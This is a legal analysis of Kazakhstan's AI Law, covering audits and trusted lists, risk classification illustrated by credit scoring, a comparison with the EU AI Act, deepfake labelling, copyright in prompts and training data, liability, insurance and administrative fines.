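The clearest implementing rules so far concern the lists of trusted high-risk systems. Government departments compile lists for their own sectors and publish them online, following the ministry's procedure. To have a system listed, its owner submits proof of intellectual property rights and a positive audit report. The department has ten working days to review the application and five more to publish a successful entry, according to Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan introduces mandatory audits for high-risk AI systems* and CADE's *Kazakhstan introduces audit requirement for high-risk AI systems*. Applicants can correct their documents and reapply.

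The audit requirement is narrower than these headlines make it sound. Under Article 19, it covers only owners or holders who apply to have a system listed, and applying is voluntary. The law attaches no specific benefit to a listing beyond public trust. A high-risk system can therefore operate without an AI audit, though it must meet the information security standards for state systems if it belongs to critical infrastructure or feeds state databases.

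According to EY, auditors follow a 2018 order on information systems and make two additional checks under the AI Law. They examine the quality and lawful use of the training data, and look for banned functions. Neither check directly measures how often the system is wrong or whether it is wrong more often about some groups of people.

In *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (2026), Khamidullina and Greshnikov, lawyers at the Kazakh firm AEQUITAS, expected high-risk systems to need full technical files and audit logs. But as of 23 June 2026, they cited no approved version of the ministry's list of required documents.

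Kazakhstan has also taken related measures that do not directly implement the law. It has approved seven national AI standards, covering risk management and other subjects, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan has approved national standards for artificial intelligence*. From 1 January 2027, enterprises will have to tell the statistics bureau which AI tools they use, for what purpose and with what effect, according to the accounting firm Moore Kazakhstan. Their answers should help show how many companies the AI Law affects.

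### A worked example: credit scoring

Suppose a bank licenses software that learns from past loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. The supplier is the software's owner and the bank is presumably its holder, although the law defines neither term. Both have the same duties.

The bank first has to check that the system is legal. The ban on social scoring, read literally, covers credit scoring, because the software rates people by predicted personal characteristics. Parliament almost certainly did not intend to outlaw ordinary lending, but the bank would be safer if it could point to a banking or credit-history law that permits such ratings. The fairness principle also forbids discrimination by property status and place of residence, but a lender has to consider what applicants own and earn, so it must be able to show that each factor relates to repayment.

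The bank would then probably classify the system as medium risk, because a breakdown would delay loans and might cost customers money but would not threaten the whole economy. A system that most of the country's banks shared would be more likely to count as high risk.

The bank can choose the software's level of autonomy by deciding how much control staff keep. Autonomy is low if a loan officer decides every case, using the score as advice. It is medium if the software approves and rejects applications but staff can reverse the result. If nobody could reverse its refusals, autonomy would be high and other laws would have to govern the software.

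The system is closed because the supplier does not disclose the model's architecture and parameters. But customer files probably count as restricted data because of bank secrecy, in which case the bank should run a local version on its own isolated servers. Sending the files to a foreign company's cloud model would be hard to defend.

The bank must now assess the system's risks, including foreseeable misuse such as staff using the scores to screen job applicants, and update the assessment every year. It must also keep the required documents, secure the system and support its users. It does not need an AI audit, because only high-risk systems are eligible for the trusted lists.

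The applicant's rights are less certain. Under the earlier draft, anyone subject to a decision made with the help of an AI system had the right to learn how the processing worked and how to object. The final law gives this right to "the user", defined as someone who uses the system for a specific function or task. A person who applies through the bank's app may qualify. If a clerk enters the details, the clerk looks more like the user, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the AI Law.

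The personal data law, as amended by the companion law, partly fills this gap by requiring the bank to consider a person's objection to automated processing within three business days and report the result.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov discuss a similar case, in which a lender's software refuses a client because of incorrect or discriminatory data. They expect the outcome of a dispute to depend on how the supplier trained the model, whether the lender could check its results and how well the lender supervised the system. The bank's yearly risk reviews would therefore be useful evidence.

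### The EU AI Act and general-purpose models

Kazakhstan's law largely follows the European model but is more general and less developed, according to *The current state of legal regulation of artificial intelligence* (Rustembekova and Zhagalov, 2026). Both laws use risk levels and ban manipulation and social scoring.

The European Union (EU) AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among the uses that normally count as high risk, so a bank there could not simply choose a lower level for the credit-scoring system. The EU bans social scoring only where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to harm in an unrelated part of life. Kazakhstan's ban resembles the first half of the EU's but leaves out these conditions, so ordinary credit scoring seems to fall under it.

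On paper, Kazakhstan's AI Law requires more for low-risk products than the EU does, because every owner must manage risk, while the EU reserves its full risk-management duty for high-risk systems. Kazakhstan's rules also took effect sooner. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The AI Law has no review clause, whereas the EU has a procedure for reviewing its bans, and the European Commission considered in a May 2026 report whether the list needs revision.

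The widest difference concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and frontier models, the most capable of them. The AI Law, as signed, has no provisions on either. It sets no threshold of computing power or capability, and it does not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents. Even its definition of a model, which refers to "specialized tasks", fits these models poorly.

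The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce wider risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

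Kazakhstan's law places the duties on whoever owns or holds the finished product. A company that builds a customer assistant on a foreign frontier model must therefore manage the risks of a model it cannot inspect. One ban could also unintentionally cover general-purpose models. It applies to systems with the "functional capability" to create and distribute prohibited output, and almost any powerful text or image generator could produce something that Kazakh law forbids. If the ministry applied this wording literally, it would have to ban most of the chatbots people in Kazakhstan already use.

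### Unclear roles and the case for predictability

Khamidullina and Greshnikov mainly criticise the law for not defining developers, distributors or integrators (companies that build other firms' AI into a product). They describe a chain in which a multinational such as OpenAI supplies a model, a local IT company adapts it and a Kazakh business owns the result. All three are responsible according to their "role", but the law does not set out what each role involves. The Institute of Parliamentarism had raised much the same problem with the earlier draft. It had also asked how an owner differed from a holder when their duties were identical, and the final law does not clarify the difference.

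Khamidullina and Greshnikov also expect compliance to be expensive, especially for small businesses that have to create new procedures. The law makes no exception for size, so a shop with a simple chatbot needs a yearly risk assessment just as a bank does, though the shop's documents can be shorter.

On the other hand, they argue that formal rules make the legal environment more predictable, and that investors often look for clear regulation before entering a market or expanding a project. The argument is convincing for the trusted lists, which have fixed deadlines, and for most of the bans. It is weaker for the questions a company has to answer first, such as whether its software is an AI system and how risky it is. Parliament amended the provisions on both after only five months.

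Rustembekova and Zhagalov consider the law mainly a framework that needs further regulations, while N. N. Turetskiy, whom they cite, thinks it already forms an independent system of regulation. The missing details favour the first view. Rustembekova and Zhagalov note that nobody has settled how a person who challenges an automated decision can gain access to the model, what standards experts should use to evaluate it, or how far a court may review it. For now, companies can settle part of the uncertainty among themselves, and Khamidullina and Greshnikov advise them to review their contracts and state clearly who is liable when an AI system fails.

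## Labelling, copyright, damages and fines

Article 21 of Kazakhstan's AI Law requires that users be told when goods or services are produced with the help of AI, though it does not say who must tell them. Stricter rules apply to synthetic output, which means images, video, audio or text that imitate a person or show events that never happened. Nobody may distribute it without both a machine-readable mark and a warning that people can see or hear. The warning must not be hard to notice, so a caption shown for half a second would presumably fail.

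An AI-written description of a washing machine does not imitate anyone, so it needs only the general notice. A fake video of a minister resigning needs both labels, even if it is an obvious parody, because the article makes no exception for satire or fiction. Article 22 leaves the procedure for machine-readable marks to the ministry. The law does not require social networks to look for them.

Owners and holders of AI systems must inform users about synthetic output. A person who watches a fake video, though, has not used any system and so is hardly a "user", while the person who made it already knows that it is fake. Parliament surely meant to protect the audience, but a defence lawyer could argue that the wording does not cover viewers. One of the companion laws partly closes this gap by allowing newspapers, broadcasters and news sites to distribute AI-made material only if they provide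 the information that the AI Law requires.

### The deepfake debate

In the Senate debate on the bill, Senator Serik Shaidarov said that even specialists struggled to recognise deepfakes, and that fraudsters used them in video calls to pose as relatives who urgently needed money. According to the Senate transcript, Vice-Minister Mun replied that compulsory labelling would prevent people from reusing content to make deepfakes. He then discussed systems for detecting fraudulent calls and controls on imported SIM cards. His claim about labelling is hard to accept, because the rule applies to finished synthetic output and does not stop anyone from feeding a genuine recording into a voice-cloning program. Fraudsters are also unlikely to label their deepfakes.

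Senate chairman Maulen Ashimbayev told Mun that the problem extended beyond calls to social networks, which were full of videos in which people appeared to make statements they had never made or to collect money for funds that did not exist. He wanted the people behind these videos prosecuted for fraud, blackmail or illegal fundraising, and said parliament should not delay.

Smyshlyaeva, the Mazhilis deputy, gave two reasons why the bill contained no criminal offence. Changes to the Criminal Code have to start as a separate bill. Deepfakes are also hard to detect, and existing tools often miss the best ones unless a person complains. She added that other countries mostly punish unlawful acts committed with deepfakes, such as fraud or damage to a reputation, rather than making the deepfakes themselves.

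The procedural reason explains a delay in creating an offence of making deepfakes, but it is not an argument against one. The difficulty of detection is not decisive either, since police often learn of fraud from its victims. The comparison with other countries is more persuasive. The offence would cover film studios and comedians unless it required some harm, and an offence that required harm would be much like those that already exist.

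Deputies had meanwhile proposed a smaller change in another bill. The Criminal Code treated the use of "information systems" as an aggravating circumstance in fraud, but Smyshlyaeva said that term covered almost no AI. The deputies proposed the broader term "object of informatisation" instead. Smyshlyaeva and Ashimbayev wanted parliament to consider tougher liability later.

### Copyright in works and prompts

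Article 23 protects a work made with AI only if a person contributed creatively to it. It also protects a prompt, the written instruction a user gives an AI system, if the prompt results from creative effort. Smyshlyaeva told senators that the prompts for a three-minute video can run to 100–200 pages and contain all the decisions of a director and a scriptwriter. She said a one-line request for a video about autumn has no such value.

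Most prompts fall in between, and the law sets no test for them. *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law*, an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, says courts or parliament will probably have to define how much human creativity is enough. Smyshlyaeva accepted that authors would need to prove their contribution, and said she had found no successful case abroad to use as a model.

The article also does not specify how the two kinds of protection fit together. If a designer writes a long, original prompt and the software produces a poster from it, the designer owns the copyright in the prompt, but it is unclear whether writing it counts as a creative contribution to the poster. If it does not, a competitor could copy the poster but not the prompt. Senator Bektayev asked who would hold and manage the rights when a company commercially uses output with no human contribution, but the law does not specify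 this. Companies that use AI for their marketing would be wise to keep drafts that show what their designers did.

### Training on other people's works

Developers may train models on copyrighted works unless the author or rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. The copyright exceptions for education and science do not cover training, so a developer cannot use them to override an objection.

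Smyshlyaeva defended the rule by arguing that training is not copying. She said a model learns from works as a person learns from art, without reproducing them or profiting from showing them, and that any copy is temporary. Objections have to be machine-readable, she argued, because AI systems read millions of items and nobody could check by hand which authors had refused.

The analogy with a human student is weaker than it sounds because a developer, unlike a reader, has to copy a novel, however briefly. Models also sometimes repeat passages of their training text almost word for word. Article 23 settles the legal question by stating that training does not involve reproduction or any other exclusive right of the author. Article 21 still makes owners and holders responsible for the legality of a model's output.

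Wolters Kluwer raises two objections to the rule. First, no mechanism yet existed for complying with machine-readable prohibitions, so an author could not be sure that a refusal would have any effect. Second, the law lets authors forbid training even though training uses no exclusive right under that law. This power closely resembles a new exclusive right, which neither the Civil Code nor the copyright law recognises. A developer who ignores a valid objection clearly breaks the AI Law, but it is uncertain what the author could claim in court if training infringes no exclusive right.

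Authors have no right to payment either. Senator Asem Rakhmetova asked how they would be compensated and whether there would be platforms where they could control the use of their work. Mun called such platforms a good idea that the ministry might consider in future, and said that AI needed a great deal of information to develop. An author can still refuse the use of their work and then sell a licence privately, though this is more realistic for a large publisher than for a poet.

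### Consumer warnings and personal data

The main companion law, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), amends consumer protection legislation to require sellers, manufacturers and contractors to tell customers about the possible risks of products and services that contain AI, and how to use them safely. They can do so in the documentation, on the packaging or in another way usual for the product. A shop that sells a robot vacuum cleaner has this duty even though it neither owns nor holds the AI system inside.

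The same law prohibits automated processing of personal data that creates, changes or ends a person's rights, unless the person consents or another law allows it. It defines automated processing as processing in which no human takes part, so a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each decision. Where the rule applies, the company must explain the procedure and its consequences and consider any objection. It does not have to let a human decide the case again, but a person who is still dissatisfied can appeal. People can also withdraw their consent to data processing, and the company then has fifteen working days to stop or give reasons for refusing.

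The ban on building databases through untargeted collection of public personal data may conflict with the copyright rule. Article 23 lets a developer gather books, articles and pictures from the internet if nobody has objected. But a large collection of web pages inevitably includes names, photographs and biographical details, so gathering it could be lawful under copyright rules and unlawful under data protection rules. Under a separate arrangement, the operator of the national AI platform removes identifying details from the data unless the body that supplied them has already done so, so the operator may receive identifiable records.

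The companion laws also contain much that has little to do with AI, including rules on digital assets, licences for surveillance equipment, retail sales and housing construction.

### Compensation and insurance

Article 24 refers claims for damage caused by AI systems to the Civil Code and leaves insurance to other laws. According to Khamidullina and Greshnikov, the Civil Code has no special provisions on harm from autonomous AI, so courts will probably apply the general rules on harm by analogy. A claimant then has to prove an unlawful act, the fault of the person responsible and a direct causal link to the damage.

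Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider it "virtually impossible" to prove that a particular programmer or owner is at fault when the harm comes from a model's complex learning process. Bektayev said in the Senate that when a person follows bad advice from an AI system, it is hard to establish in law what caused the loss, because a human decision came between the advice and the loss.

Proving fault is probably not "virtually impossible" when the claim is against an owner. Khamidullina and Greshnikov give examples of fault that a court could recognise without understanding the model, such as using a consumer chatbot to assess borrowers or refusing to set up human oversight. A missing risk assessment would be similar evidence. A claim against a developer is harder, since the flaw may lie in training that only the developer can examine. Khamidullina and Greshnikov propose making developers liable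 for design flaws regardless of fault, so that victims would not have to prove it. For systems that are not autonomous, Smyshlyaeva took a more traditional view, telling senators that responsibility lies with the person who owns and operates the system and with the developer, according to their contracts.

Insurance could pay victims before these questions are settled. The Mazhilis version of the bill provided only for voluntary cover. A Senate amendment allowed other laws to make insurance compulsory, but did not itself require anyone to buy it. Mun said the ministry was working on compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, but that it was too early to require it for medium-risk ones because the ministry first had to study the market. Bektayev warned that voluntary cover would leave victims unprotected and that there were no settled standards for the policies. In June 2026, Khamidullina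 and Greshnikov were still advising companies to take out voluntary cover.

### Article 641-1: offences and fines

The AI Law contains no penalties of its own. Article 30 refers to other laws, chiefly the new Article 641-1 of the Code of Administrative Offences, which the other companion law added. EY (2025) describes two offences, both for owners and holders:

- failing to inform users about synthetic output that may mislead them
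- failing to manage the risks of a high-risk system, if this harms people's health or well-being, spreads prohibited or false information, leads to discrimination or causes other harm, and is not a crime

Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* lists the fines in MCI, the unit the state uses to set them. According to EY, an offence counts as a repeat if it is committed within a year of the first.

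| Offender | First offence | Repeat offence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 MCI (64,875 tenge) | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 MCI (86,500 tenge) | 50 MCI (216,250 tenge) |
| Medium-sized business | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) | 70 MCI (302,750 tenge) |
| Large business | 100 MCI (432,500 tenge) | 200 MCI (865,000 tenge) |

EY puts the highest fine at $1,700. Khamidullina and Greshnikov say that the fines are not significant for medium-sized and large firms, and expect bad publicity to harm banks and telecoms companies more. QazMonitor's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Lack of AI Content Labeling* reports that the authorities could suspend or ban a large company's AI systems after repeated violations. Such a sanction would worry a bank far more than the fine, but neither EY nor Ulitin mentions it, so the claim should be treated with caution.

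According to EY, Article 641-1 sets no fine for most breaches of the AI Law. Owners face no fine under it for choosing too low a risk level, keeping no documents, offering no user support or ignoring an author's objection to training. Even for a high-risk system, neglecting the yearly risk assessment leads to a fine only if someone is harmed. The article doesn't list breaches of the seven bans as offences either. Someone who runs a banned social-scoring system would be fined under it only if the system were high-risk and poor risk management led to harm, although data protection or criminal law might also apply. Oddly, a missing label on a video can therefore bring a larger fine than a banned system that has not yet harmed anyone.

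Ulitin's summary is broader, listing "owners or users" as offenders and not limiting the second offence to high-risk systems. EY's version is safer to rely on because it is more detailed and matches Article 21, which places the duty to inform on owners and holders.

In June 2026, five months after the law took effect, Khamidullina and Greshnikov treated enforcement as still to come. They contrasted court practice on AI with the well-developed practice on personal data breaches, in which courts frequently hold companies liable. For now, a company that misuses AI may face greater legal risk under the data protection rules than under the AI law.

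### A worked example: a fake celebrity advertisement

Suppose a small advertising agency uses AI to make a video in which a famous singer recommends a supermarket chain. The singer doesn't know about the video, and it has no label.

The video is clearly synthetic output because it imitates a real person's face and voice in a scene that never took place. The agency should have added a machine-readable mark and a clear warning. A television channel that shows the video also breaks the media law. Labels would have disclosed the video's origin but would not have given the agency permission to use the singer's face.

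The fine depends on whose AI system made the video. If the agency runs a model on its own computers, it is at least the holder and faces a fine of 86,500 tenge, or 216,250 tenge if it repeats the offence within a year. If the supermarket chain made the video with its own system, the fine for a large business is 432,500 tenge. But many agencies subscribe to an online video generator. In that case the agency appears to be a user, and the generator's owner, which may be a foreign company, has the duty to inform. On EY's reading, the agency could escape the fine even though it chose the singer, wrote the script and left out the warning. The fine also doesn't depend on how many people saw the video.

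Paying a fine does not settle claims for compensation. The singer could sue under the Civil Code for damage to reputation and for lost income, for example if a rival chain cancelled a real advertising contract. Fault should be much easier to prove here than in a dispute over a faulty model, because people at the agency deliberately chose whom to imitate. The singer would still have to show that the video caused the cancellation. Customers would have a weaker case, since they would need to prove that they shopped there because of the singer and lost money as a result. If the video had instead asked viewers to send money to a nonexistent charity, the police could treat it as fraud.
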